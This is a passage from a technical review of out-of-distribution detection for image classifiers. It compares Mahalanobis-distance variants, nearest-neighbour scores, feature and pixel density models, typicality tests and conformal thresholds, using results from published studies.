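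The details of fine-tuning can matter just as much. Müller and Hein compared two versions of ViT-B16 that started from the same pretrained weights but were fine-tuned with different learning rates and image augmentation. The newer version was slightly more accurate, at 85.1% against 84.5%. But with the plain distance, its FPR@95 on NINCO was 69.8%, against 31.3% for the older one. Rescaling lowered the newer version's rate to 45.9%, which is still worse than the older version's rate without rescaling.

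An engineer therefore can't choose a network for this purpose by its architecture, pretraining data or accuracy. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026) looked for properties of the in-distribution features that would predict how well the Mahalanobis distance works, and settled on two.

The first is local intrinsic dimensionality, which is roughly the number of directions in which the data spread out around a typical point. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle around a point captures four times as many neighbours. In m dimensions it captures 2ᵐ times as many. Janiak and colleagues estimate m from the distances r₁, …, r₅₀ to an input's 50 nearest neighbours:

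m = −1 / (average of log(rⱼ/r₅₀)).

If most of the neighbours are nearly as far away as the fiftieth, the logarithms are close to zero and m is large.

The second property is how quickly the variance within classes decreases from one direction to the next. It is measured by |s|, the size of the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the shared covariance's variances λ₁, λ₂, …, sorted from largest to smallest. A steep slope means that most of the variation lies in a few directions. Across networks, a lower product m|s| was associated with a lower FPR@95, for both the plain and the relative distance.

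The correlation is useful, but the explanation for it is incomplete. Janiak and colleagues argue that the two properties compensate for each other, so classes need to be very compact if the data vary in few directions locally but can be looser if the data vary in many. That would explain why neither property is enough alone, but it doesn't really explain why a smaller product should be better.

### Adjustable scaling

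Müller and Hein's method removes length completely, while the plain distance keeps all of it. Janiak and colleagues put both on one scale by replacing z with

z / ‖z‖^β.

Dividing a feature vector z by ‖z‖^β gives it length ‖z‖^(1−β). Setting β = 0 leaves the features unchanged, and β = 1 gives them all length 1. If one vector is four times as long as another, β = 0.5 reduces the ratio to two, and β = −1 increases it to sixteen. Of the values tried, from −2 to 2, the best one varied widely with the network and the OOD set.

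Janiak and colleagues therefore choose β for each network, using ID data alone. They compute m|s| for each candidate value and take the most pronounced turning point inside the range, which for most networks is a peak. This seems to conflict with the finding that a lower m|s| is better across networks. They argue that a pattern across networks needn't hold within one network as β changes, and they link the turning points to how much the scores of ID inputs vary. They fit a formula for that variation using m, |s| and the curvature of the variance spectrum, and its median rank correlation with the measured variation was 0.54, which is moderate support.

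In practice, choosing β improves only slightly on full rescaling (β = 1). Over 21 networks and five OOD sets, the average FPR@95 was 40.4% for the plain distance, 37.6% with β = 1 and 37.2% with the chosen β. Choosing β does avoid some of the harm that full rescaling causes. For the augreg ViT-B16, FPR@95 was 35.7% with no rescaling, 38.7% with β = 1 and 35.8% with the chosen β. But for the large version of EVA02, another vision transformer, the chosen β gave 40.2%, worse than both fixed settings (37.8% and 37.0%).

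### A disagreement about the relative distance

The relative distance, which subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data, was meant to help with near-OOD inputs. Müller and Hein's results suggest that rescaling makes it mostly unnecessary, while Janiak and colleagues' results favour it. These are the average FPR@95 values on NINCO:

| Score | Müller and Hein, 44 networks | Janiak and colleagues, 21 networks |
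| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain distance | 53.8% | 46.5% |
| Plain distance, rescaled features | 42.9% | 45.0% |
| Relative distance | 49.2% | 42.8% |
| Relative distance, rescaled features | 43.2% | 42.1% |

In Müller and Hein's study, the plain distance with rescaled features beats the relative distance by more than six points. In the other study, the relative distance without rescaling beats the plain distance with rescaling by about two points. When both distances use rescaled features and the results are averaged over all five OOD sets, the plain distance wins by four points in Müller and Hein's study, and the two distances are level in the other.

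Part of the reason is that the studies cover different networks. Müller and Hein tested 44 networks, many of them convolutional and all trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. Janiak and colleagues tested only transformers, some of which had never been fine-tuned on ImageNet, and the relative distance helps those networks most. For a version of EVA02 fine-tuned only on the larger dataset, it lowered the average FPR@95 from 56.5% to 36.7%. This fits Ren and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning removes most of the benefit. There are exceptions, such as DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels, for which the relative distance raised FPR@95 on NINCO from 42.4% to 57.7%.

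The studies' results also conflict for the same network, so differences between networks can't be the whole explanation. For the large EVA02, rescaling lowered FPR@95 on NINCO from 22.2% to 18.6% in Müller and Hein's tests and raised it from 35.6% to 38.8% in Janiak and colleagues' tests. The two groups also report different ImageNet accuracies for this network, 90.1% and 84.8%. They probably prepared the images or measured the networks differently. The published rankings of these scores may not carry over to another system, so it helps to compare the scores on the system in question.

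### Choosing the layer

All of these results use the last hidden layer, just before classification. In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) used CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, to test whether that is the right place to measure. Each feature in a convolutional network is a grid of values covering the image, so they averaged each grid to a single number and used the resulting vector to compute the distance. They repeated this after every operation in the network.

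Anthony and Kamnitsas first tested artificial artefacts. They trained ResNet18, a small convolutional network, to distinguish enlarged hearts from collapsed lungs, then pasted grey squares into the test scans. The squares were easier to detect in earlier layers than in the last hidden layer, and white rings were easiest to detect at a different depth from the squares. They also tried a weighted sum of the distances from several layers, but the best weights for one artefact made the other harder to detect.

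They then tested detection on real differences between scans. In one test, they trained networks to recognise fluid around the lungs, using only scans without medical devices, and used scans with pacemakers as OOD inputs. They labelled half of the frontal scans by hand because CheXpert's own labels don't separate pacemakers from other devices. In the other test, they trained only on men's scans and used women's scans as OOD inputs. The table shows AUROC for ResNet18 and for VGG16, an older convolutional network.

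| Score | ResNet18, pacemakers | ResNet18, sex | VGG16, pacemakers | VGG16, sex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 58.4% | 57.0% | 58.3% | 56.6% |
| Distance, last hidden layer | 57.1% | 55.6% | 55.8% | 55.2% |
| Sum of distances, all layers | 64.5% | 64.3% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Sum without last hidden layer | 71.4% | 70.3% | 67.4% | 66.7% |
| Distance, best single layer | 75.1% | 72.2% | 76.4% | 76.3% |

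At the last hidden layer, the distance did little better than guessing and slightly worse than confidence, plausibly because a network can recognise fluid without keeping information about pacemakers in its final features.

The bottom row uses the best single layer, which nobody knows in advance. Anthony and Kamnitsas found it by trying every layer on the OOD scans themselves, and it differed between the two tests in both networks. The row is therefore an upper limit for a single layer. The equal-weight sum without the last hidden layer is more realistic because it needs no such search. It came within four points of that limit in ResNet18 but fell about nine points short in VGG16.

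### One detector for each depth

Since different artefacts show up at different depths, Anthony and Kamnitsas propose running several detectors at once. They divide the network into four branches, separated by the points where it reduces the resolution of its grids. Within a branch, they standardise the distance D at each layer, using the mean and standard deviation of that layer's distances on the training data, and add up the results:

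branch score = Σ (D − mean) / (standard deviation).

Standardising stops a layer with large distances from dominating the sum. The system rejects an input if any branch's score exceeds that branch's threshold. Using only the layers that follow a ReLU generally worked better. With those layers, the deepest branch of ResNet18 had an AUROC of 76.2% for pacemakers, and the third branch was best for sex, at 71.8%.

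With this design, an engineer no longer has to guess the right depth but does have to set four thresholds. Anthony and Kamnitsas chose them by a grid search on the same two OOD tasks that they used for evaluation. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of ID scans accepted and the share of OOD scans rejected, was 71.4%. A single weighted sum of layers, also tuned on OOD scans, reached 68.1%. They describe the 71.4% as an upper bound and leave setting thresholds without OOD data to future work.

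Extra detectors also produce extra false alarms. If each of four detectors accepts 95% of ID inputs and their mistakes are independent, only 81% of ID inputs pass all four. If each detector accepts 98.75% instead, at most 5% of ID inputs are rejected, but each detector then misses more OOD inputs.

Later work supports the finding that the best layer varies, but also shows that this is hard to exploit. Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested every layer of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. They used an energy score rather than a distance, on the assumption that OOD images have higher energies than ID images. A layer's energy is minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of its outputs. The best layers for detecting new classes tended to be late in the network, while early layers also did well at detecting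 corrupted versions of familiar images.

Knowing the best layer for each OOD set would raise the near-OOD AUROC from 87.6% with the logits to 90.3%, and the far-OOD AUROC from 91.2% to 96.0%. But it would also be necessary to know whether higher or lower energy indicates an OOD image at that layer, because some of the most useful layers gave OOD images lower energies than ID images, the reverse of what the method relies on. Without this knowledge, the best of three ways of combining all the layers reached only 85.1% on near-OOD and 89.0% on far-OOD, worse than the logits alone.

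They also tested the multi-layer Mahalanobis distance, which had an AUROC of 99.2% on handwritten digits, which look nothing like CIFAR-10 photographs, but only 60.4% on near-OOD images. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) gives another reason for caution. It examines confidence-based scores for networks used to classify images into categories they were not specifically trained on. In these networks, a single intermediate layer gave at best small and inconsistent improvements over the final one.

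The last hidden layer is a sensible default for detecting new classes. If the main worry is an artefact, a new device in the image or a change of scanner, the X-ray results are a good reason to add a separate detector at an earlier layer.

### Checks that need only ID data

A builder can check a set of features before collecting any OOD inputs. The simplest check is to compare the lengths of the training vectors with those of artificial vectors drawn from the fitted Gaussians. If the real lengths vary much more, rescaling is likely to help. Another check is to plot length against Mahalanobis score for held-out ID inputs. In most of the networks that Müller and Hein examined this way, long vectors got high scores whether or not the input was familiar. The link between length and score was much weaker after rescaling.

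Another check is whether the features within each class are Gaussian. One can subtract each class mean from the features of that class and compare the values along a few directions with a normal distribution, using a quantile plot for each direction. Gaussian features give a straight line. In networks where the plain distance did badly, Müller and Hein found many more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce.

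They also measure how well one shared covariance fits all the classes. If Sₖ is the covariance of class k, the relative mismatch is the matrix

A = S^(−1/2) (Sₖ − S) S^(−1/2),

and its average squared size over all directions is

(2 tr(A²) + tr(A)²) / (d(d + 2)).

The score averaged 0.26 over classes for SwinV2-B, so a class's variance typically differed from the shared variance by about 51%. Rescaling reduced the score to 0.12. For the augreg ViT-B16, it was 0.05 both before and after rescaling. Sampling noise raises the score for small classes, adding about 2/n for n Gaussian examples, or 0.05 for a class of 40.

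This score is better for judging a change to one network than for choosing between networks. A version of ViT-B16 had a better score than a version of EVA02 (0.12 against 0.21), but its average FPR@95 with the plain distance was much worse (47.1% against 25.5%).

The check's false alarms, meaning the ID inputs it rejects, can be concentrated in certain classes, which matters if one of those classes is a rare disease. At the 95% threshold, the plain distance on SwinV2-B rejected images from 634 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and rescaling raised this to 728. A random 5% of the images would come from roughly 900 classes, so the false alarms were still concentrated after rescaling, but less so.

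Black images, single-colour images and random noise are easy to generate, so it makes sense to run them through the finished check even when the features have been rescaled. One of Müller and Hein's networks, a version of DeiT3 trained only on ImageNet, still failed 15 of the 17 noise tests with rescaled features.

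## Using nearest neighbours or a fitted density instead

The Mahalanobis distance reduces each class to a mean and assumes that the data thin out smoothly around it. Suppose a class contains both front views and side views. Along one feature, these form two equal clusters centred at −5 and 5, each with variance 1, so the class has mean 0 and variance 26. An input at 0, where there are hardly any training data, gets a squared distance of 0 and is rated as familiar as possible, while an input at the centre of either cluster gets 25/26, or about 0.96.

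In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) avoid this problem by comparing a new input with individual training inputs. They also tested the features of each class for normality, and the test rejected the Gaussian assumption.

### The nearest-neighbour score

The procedure needs no class labels and no covariance matrix.

1. Run every training input through the network, divide each feature vector by its length, and store the results.
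2. Compute the features of the new input and divide them by their length in the same way.
3. Measure the ordinary Euclidean distance from the new vector to every stored vector.
4. Take the kth smallest of these distances, rₖ, as the score, and reject the input if it is above a threshold.

The score also gives a rough density estimate. A ball of radius rₖ around the input contains k of the n training vectors, so the density there is about k/n divided by the ball's volume. A smaller rₖ therefore means a higher density.

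With k = 1, a single mislabelled or corrupted training image makes everything near it look familiar. A larger k reduces this effect but uses neighbours farther from the input. Sun and colleagues tried ten values from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. The best k is smaller when fewer vectors are stored, and it was 10 when they kept a random 1% of ImageNet.

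A single k for all classes can work poorly for rare ones. If a class has 40 training examples and k is 200, at least 160 of the neighbours must come from other classes, so even an ordinary member of that class may get a high score.

The main drawback of the nearest-neighbour check is its memory use. For ImageNet and a network with 2,048 features, it stores about 2.6 billion numbers, whereas the class means and covariance matrix of the Mahalanobis distance take about 6 million. Searching the full set raised the time per image from 7.04 to 10.31 milliseconds. With the 1% sample, the extra time was too small to appear in the measurements and FPR@95 hardly changed (54.3% against 54.7%), so storing only a sample is often an easy way to solve the memory problem.

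Dividing by length is essential here, since FPR@95 on ImageNet was 61 points worse without it. Sun and colleagues explain that ID images had longer feature vectors than OOD images, so even similar ID images could lie far apart. But Müller and Hein often found longer vectors for OOD photographs, so which images have longer vectors probably depends on the network. As with Mahalanobis++, the division also discards any information in the length.

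### How it compares with the Mahalanobis distance

The table shows FPR@95 for one CIFAR-10 network.

| OOD images | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| House numbers | 9.2% | 28.0% |
| LSUN | 67.7% | 18.5% |
| iSUN | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Textures | 23.2% | 26.7% |
| Places365 | 83.5% | 47.8% |
| Average | 37.9% | 29.2% |

The Mahalanobis distance does better than the nearest-neighbour score on three of the five sets, but it does so badly on the other two that its average is worse. An engineer who can't predict which inputs will turn up may reasonably prefer the nearest-neighbour score because its failures are milder.

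On ImageNet, the difference was larger. With an ordinary ResNet-50, the average FPR@95 was 54.7% for nearest neighbours and 87.4% for the Mahalanobis distance. ODIN, which uses the logits, averaged 56.5% and did better than nearest neighbours on three of the four OOD sets. Nearest neighbours had the lower average because of the textures set, where it accepted 10.9% of the images and ODIN accepted 50.2%.

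Nearest neighbours did much better on a network trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in latent space and pushes other images away. On this network, nearest neighbours had an FPR@95 of 38.5%, compared with 63.2% for a Mahalanobis check.

Some of the advantage over the standard Mahalanobis distance may come from the rescaling, which alone more than halved that distance's FPR@95 on Müller and Hein's contrastively trained ResNet50. The relative Mahalanobis distance is also a stronger baseline than the standard one, as the next comparison shows.

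### Fitting a density to the features

Another option is to fit a probability density to the training features and reject inputs where it is low. The simplest flexible choice is a Gaussian mixture, which adds up several Gaussian clouds with different weights:

p(z) = π₁ N(z; μ₁, S₁) + … + π_K N(z; μ_K, S_K).

A Gaussian mixture with one component per class and a shared covariance is the model behind the Mahalanobis distance. Extra components can fit a class that forms two clusters, but each component needs enough data to estimate its mean and covariance.

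A normalizing flow is a neural network f that can run in both directions. It maps data to points u = f(z) that should follow a standard Gaussian. The density of the original input is then

log p(z) = log N(f(z); 0, I) + log |det ∂f/∂z|.

The second term measures how much f stretches the space around z. If f spreads a small region over a large volume of the Gaussian, the region contains more probability for its size, so its density is higher.

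A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from data. The trained denoiser also defines a smooth path from any input to a point in pure Gaussian noise. The density of the input is the density of that endpoint, corrected for stretching along the path, much as in a flow.

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, fitted diffusion models to the features of trained ResNet-18 classifiers. They used the OpenOOD benchmark, which let them compare their results with published scores for the same networks. They tested the full density, the density of the noise end point alone, and a score based on the denoising error. The last is closer to a confidence score than to a density, because it takes the classifier's five most likely classes, measures how well the diffusion model predicts the noise when conditioned on each,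 and checks whether one class stands out.

The table gives AUROC, with ImageNet-200 standing for a 200-class version of ImageNet.

| Score | CIFAR-10 near / far | CIFAR-100 near / far | ImageNet-200 near / far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% / 93.0% | 80.2% / 82.4% | 81.6% / 93.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% / 92.2% | 80.2% / 82.9% | 82.6% / 88.1% |
| Diffusion, full density | 87.3% / 91.7% | 76.2% / 79.4% | 52.2% / 63.8% |
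| Diffusion, noise end point | 89.4% / 92.5% | 75.9% / 78.1% | 59.1% / 71.1% |
| Diffusion, denoising error | 87.7% / 90.4% | 79.5% / 76.8% | 80.9% / 85.7% |
| Single Gaussian | 69.2% / 75.4% | 70.5% / 67.2% | 70.9% / 77.2% |
| Gaussian mixture | 62.9% / 64.8% | 63.6% / 75.1% | 64.9% / 65.8% |

Järve and colleagues conclude that densities on features can perform about as well as the leading methods, which is fair for CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-200, however, the full density was barely better than guessing on near-OOD images, and a single Gaussian without correlations beat it by almost 19 points. They suspect that the diffusion model was too small or undertrained for 200 classes. On CIFAR-100, the densities of held-out ID images had drifted away from those of the training images, which suggests overfitting.

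The diffusion models took about 200 minutes to train for each CIFAR dataset and 19 hours for ImageNet-200, while the single Gaussian took less than a minute. Nearest neighbours need no training, and they beat both diffusion densities in every column of the table.

### Why densities of images failed

Järve and colleagues worked with features because density models had already failed on raw pixels. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles. The model assigned a higher density to photographs of house numbers, which averaged 2.389 bits per dimension, than to CIFAR-10 test images, which averaged 3.464. Fewer bits mean a higher density.

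A check that rejects low densities would therefore accept the house-number images more readily than the ID images. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the gap adds up to about 3,300 bits, so a typical house-number image has a density around 2³³⁰⁰ times as high as a typical CIFAR-10 image.

Two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way, and averaging five copies of Glow did not help. A model trained on house numbers gives CIFAR-10 images lower densities, so the effect runs in only one direction. Images of a single colour had the highest densities, at 0.589 bits.

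Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result by saying that the house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same average pixel values but less variation. For example, a one-dimensional Gaussian model with mean 0 and variance σ² has a log density at x of −x²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Averaged over data with mean 0 and variance v, this is −v/(2σ²) plus the same constant, so data that vary less than the training data get a higher average log density.

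For a general model, they approximate the gap in average log density between OOD and ID data as

½ tr(H (S_OOD − S_ID)),

where H contains the second derivatives of the log density at the shared mean. For a restricted version of Glow that stretches space equally everywhere, they showed that this is positive for house numbers whatever the network's weights. As a further test, they moved pixel values closer to mid-grey, and the density rose as predicted. The approximation is crude, but it also correctly predicts which datasets get higher densities under a model trained on ImageNet.

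Later papers looked for causes in the images and in the models. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, argue that density mostly reflects how simple an image is. They correct for this using an estimate of the image's complexity, such as its compressed file size. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that complexity also strongly affects the likelihoods of diffusion models.

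*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) attributes the failure to architecture. Flows reach high densities mainly by predicting pixels from their neighbours and by learning generic graphical features that work on almost any photograph, so they don't need to learn what a horse or a truck looks like.

These explanations fit together fairly well. A model that mostly predicts each pixel from its neighbours will give simple, smooth images a high density, and such images also tend to vary less. If this account is right, features from a classifier should suffer less from the problem, because the later layers have discarded much of the pixel detail. Järve and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 support this, but their results on ImageNet-200 don't.

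### The densest point can be one that never occurs

Even a perfect density model would also have a problem, because the point of highest density can be far from nearly every sample. A standard Gaussian in d dimensions has its highest density at the mean. The squared distance of a sample from the mean again follows a chi-squared distribution, so for d = 3,072 it averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of 78. Nearly every sample is therefore at a distance of about 55 from the mean.

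The density at the mean is e¹⁵³⁶ times higher than at a distance of about 55, but samples almost never fall near the mean. Probability is density multiplied by volume, and a small ball around the mean has almost no volume compared with the shell at that distance.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image. The grey image has the highest density, but every sample drawn from the Gaussian looks like noise. Similarly, the vector of zeros that passed the Mahalanobis check on SwinV2-B lay closer to a class mean than real training inputs did.

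The 2019 paper proposes that the house numbers have high density for the same reason, since a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates images that look like them. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath disagreed in 2021, arguing that the failure comes from errors in the fitted model.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Putting the same data on a different scale can change how inputs rank by density. Suppose a positive quantity x has density e⁻ˣ. The density is 0.90 at x = 0.1 and 0.37 at x = 1, so the first value looks more familiar. On a logarithmic scale, y = log x, the density becomes x e⁻ˣ, which is 0.09 at the first point and still 0.37 at the second. The order reverses because the logarithm spreads small values over a wider range.

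A linear transformation, such as multiplying every value by a constant, doesn't change the ranking because it stretches space equally everywhere. But each layer of a network applies a nonlinear transformation, and dividing features by their length is also nonlinear. Two inputs can therefore swap places in the ranking from one layer to the next.

The ideal score is the ratio p_OOD(x)/p_ID(x), which measures how much more likely the input is under the OOD distribution than under the ID distribution. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. Li and colleagues argue that the ID density alone generally gives no information about this ratio.

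ID density alone is enough if OOD inputs are spread evenly over the space, because p_OOD is then constant and the ratio depends only on p_ID. Järve and colleagues prove that ranking by ID density gives the best possible AUROC in this case. Sun and colleagues' proof that their method matches an ideal classifier also assumes that OOD inputs are spread evenly outside the dense ID region. They call the method free of distributional assumptions, which is true for the ID data.

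Whether inputs are spread evenly also depends on the coordinates. Using a density or nearest-neighbour score on a layer's features therefore means assuming that unfamiliar inputs are spread fairly evenly through that layer's latent space.

### A better fit can detect worse

Li and colleagues give a small example in which the density that best fits the ID data misranks inputs. The ID data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the OOD data follow a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1. They fit a Gaussian with variance 1 and an adjustable mean μ to the ID data, and use its density as the score. The best fit is μ = 0, which ranks inputs by their distance from zero. It therefore gives −2 and 2 the same score, although −2 is far more likely to be an ID input. Its AUROC is 0.855.

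With μ far to the left, the model fits the ID data very poorly, but its density falls steadily as x increases. It therefore ranks inputs from left to right, the same order as the ideal ratio, and the AUROC rises to 0.921.

The example shows that fitting and detecting are different goals, but it doesn't show how to build a better check. Moving μ to the left helps only because the OOD data are known to lie on the right. If they were centred at −2, the AUROC would be 0.079.

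For their second result, they fitted a Gaussian mixture to the ImageNet features of a real network, a ResNet-50, with one Gaussian per class and a shared covariance, as in the Mahalanobis method. Then they gradually replaced the covariance with the identity matrix, which gives every direction the same variance. The fit to ID data got worse at every step, while detection of photographs from new classes steadily improved.

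With the identity matrix, the Mahalanobis distance becomes the Euclidean distance, so the low-variance directions lose their extra weight. For these photographs, those directions seem to have added more noise than signal. Kamoi and Kobayashi found the reverse with a CIFAR-10 network and images of house numbers, so the identity matrix isn't always better.

Li and colleagues found a less regular pattern in flows trained on celebrity faces. The worst-fitting models were poor at detecting CIFAR-10 images, but beyond some point a better fit also reduced AUROC. By contrast, Järve and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 their diffusion densities detected out-of-distribution inputs much better than simple densities did. Improving a very poor density model probably helps, but a better fit does not guarantee better detection.

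A density model can also capture differences that don't matter for the task. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that learns the frequency of each breed could rate any dog as 100 times more unusual than any cat. If the purpose is to detect other animals, the model should ignore breeds, but it can't learn this from the data.

### Testing for typical inputs

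If very high densities are as suspicious as very low ones, a check can reject both. The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues takes a batch of M inputs and rejects it if

| −(1/M) Σ log p(xₘ) − H | > ε,

where H is the average of −log p over the training data. To set ε, they repeatedly draw batches of the same size from held-out ID data and see how much the average varies.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected 42% of batches of two house-number images and 100% of batches of ten, with a false alarm rate of about 1%. A hospital might use such a test to notice that a whole day's scans look odd, but it can't wait for ten similar inputs to check a single patient.

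The test also fails when OOD inputs have densities typical of ID data. For Glow trained on celebrity faces, the densities of CIFAR-10 images peaked at almost the same value as those of the faces, so no batch size would have been enough to detect them. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, the test rejected only about 20% of batches of 150 images.

Li and colleagues object that whether an input is typical depends on which property you check. In the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian, a vector of zeros has an abnormal length but an ordinary average, since the coordinates of a sample average close to zero. A vector whose coordinates are all 1 has the typical length, about 55, but its average is 55 standard deviations too high. A test of length therefore catches only the first vector, and a test of the average catches only the second.

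In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) respond to this kind of problem by checking more than one property. They train a flow on the ID images and use it to map each new image back to noise. The 3,072 noise values from an ID image should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and there are enough of them to run a statistical test on a single image.

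The method uses two tests. The Anderson–Darling test compares the sorted values with a normal distribution. The second test computes how strongly the values repeat at each frequency and divides the standard deviation of these strengths by their mean. This ratio is about 1 for independent noise and higher if the values contain a pattern. Each result is ranked against those from held-out ID images, and the higher rank is the score. The ranking also lets a user set the false-alarm rate using ID data alone.

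The table compares AUROC for several scores that use the same flow. The third column shows results for the complexity correction of Serrà and colleagues, which uses the file size of the compressed image.

| ID data, OOD data | Density | Typicality | Complexity correction | Noise tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 10.5% | 79.0% | 78.2% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-10, faces | 49.6% | 42.1% | 61.5% | 67.1% |
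| House numbers, CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 95.4% | 72.9% | 98.6% |
| Faces, CIFAR-10 | 72.8% | 68.8% | 22.4% | 91.0% |
| Faces, house numbers | 17.9% | 65.6% | 7.7% | 98.6% |

The noise tests score highest in every comparison in the table, and they largely fix the original failure on house numbers. The complexity correction also fixes it, but makes detection much worse when the model is trained on faces. But even the noise tests reach only 67.1% when separating faces from CIFAR-10 images.

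Their known weakness is plain backgrounds. The flow doesn't turn large areas of constant colour into proper noise, even in ID images, so the first test raises false alarms on them. Bomatter and colleagues acknowledge that no single test can detect every kind of dependence. Li and colleagues' objection therefore still applies, although an unfamiliar image now has to look ordinary in more than one respect to go undetected. All these results are for 32 by 32 pixel images.

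### When to prefer each score

The Mahalanobis distance on rescaled features is a good starting point when memory is limited or when the system can't keep records derived from individual training inputs, as may happen with patient data. It needs enough examples to estimate the covariance, or a shrinkage estimate if there are too few.

Nearest neighbours are the better choice when classes have irregular shapes or several clusters, or when the network was trained contrastively. They are also quick to set up. A builder should check what fraction of in-distribution inputs is rejected in the smallest classes, and lower k if that fraction is too high.

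A flow or diffusion model on the features is harder to justify. It takes hours to train and may fit badly without obvious signs. In the comparison by Järve and colleagues, the diffusion densities beat nearest neighbours on a few OOD sets, but their average AUROC was lower for all three ID datasets, on both near-OOD and far-OOD images. A density model makes most sense for a team that already has one for another purpose and can compare it with the simpler scores.

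Pixel density with a single lower threshold is a poor choice for images. The noise tests are more promising. Unlike any score based on a classifier's features, they can respond to details the classifier has discarded. This matters because, as Li and colleagues show, some unfamiliar inputs have features that overlap with those of familiar ones.

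## Setting the threshold and handling flagged inputs

A distance or density score only ranks inputs, so a system also needs a threshold to decide which ones to reject. Its builder rarely has OOD inputs like the ones the system will receive, and so usually sets the threshold using ID inputs alone, choosing a value that rejects a small, known share of them.

### Why training data give too tight a threshold

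The training data are the obvious choice for setting the threshold. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) notes that Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour method sets its threshold so that 95% to 99% of training inputs pass.

Setting a Mahalanobis distance threshold from the training points can go badly wrong because the mean and covariance were fitted to those same points. For Gaussian data, *Assessing and Visualizing Matrix Variate Normality* (2019) states that the squared distances of the fitted points follow a scaled beta distribution, so with N training points they cannot exceed about N, however unusual a point is. *New insights into the statistical properties of M-estimators* (2017) explains that, because the covariance is estimated, the squared distances of new points follow a beta prime distribution, which has no maximum.

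When a single Gaussian class is fitted to 5,000 training inputs with 1,024 features each, those inputs have an average squared distance of 1,024, and 95% of them score below about 1,090. New inputs from the same class average about 1,289, with a standard deviation of about 64, so a threshold of 1,090 would reject nearly all of them instead of the intended 5%.

The network has adapted to the training data too. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that training features reliably collapse towards their class means in many settings, while test features do not. With nearest-neighbour methods the problem is simpler, because the closest stored vector to a training input is its own, at distance zero.

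The threshold should come from in-distribution inputs that were not used to train the network or fit the check. In medicine, all scans from one patient should go on the same side of the split.

### From a quantile to a p-value

Suppose a hospital holds out 999 familiar scans and wants to reject 5% of future familiar scans. It sorts the held-out scores and rejects any new scan that scores above the 950th smallest. If the new scan is also familiar, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The hospital rejects it if it lands in the top 50, which happens 5% of the time.

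A conformal p-value expresses the same comparison as a number:

p = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of held-out inputs. If 29 of the 999 scans score at least as high as the new one, p is 0.03. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, explain why flagging every input with p ≤ 0.05 gives a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. The features don't have to be Gaussian. The argument only requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the held-out inputs and the new one would not change their joint probabilities.

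The guarantee covers only false alarms. A check that ignored the scan and flagged 5% of inputs at random would satisfy it, but would catch only 5% of unfamiliar scans. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022) point out in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that no theoretical guarantee about detection is possible without some knowledge of the OOD inputs. A p-value of 0.03 also doesn't mean the scan has a 3% chance of being familiar.

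The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the held-out sets the hospital might have drawn. For any one set, the actual rate follows a Beta distribution. With 99 held-out scans, it is between about 2% and 9% in nine cases out of ten, and with 999 it is between about 4% and 6%. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked this on 53 separate sets of 10,000 house-number images, and the rates varied as the Beta distribution predicts.

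A hospital that wants more certainty about its false-alarm rate can set a lower nominal rate. With 999 held-out scans, a nominal rate of 3.9% gives 95% confidence that the actual rate is at most 5%. Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values that give this kind of assurance at every threshold at once, but using these p-values sometimes detects fewer outliers.

### Who gets the false alarms

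False alarms can be concentrated in certain classes, so the overall false-alarm rate depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose 90% of scans come from healthy patients, and the check rejects 3% of those scans and 23% of the scans that show a disease. The overall rate is 5%. If the share of diseased patients rises to 30%, the overall rate becomes 9%, even though neither kind of scan has changed. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes this problem and proposes a separate threshold for each class. This requires enough held-out examples of every class, because the smallest possible p-value with n examples is 1/(n + 1). With 40 examples it is 0.024, so no input could be flagged at the 1% level for that class.

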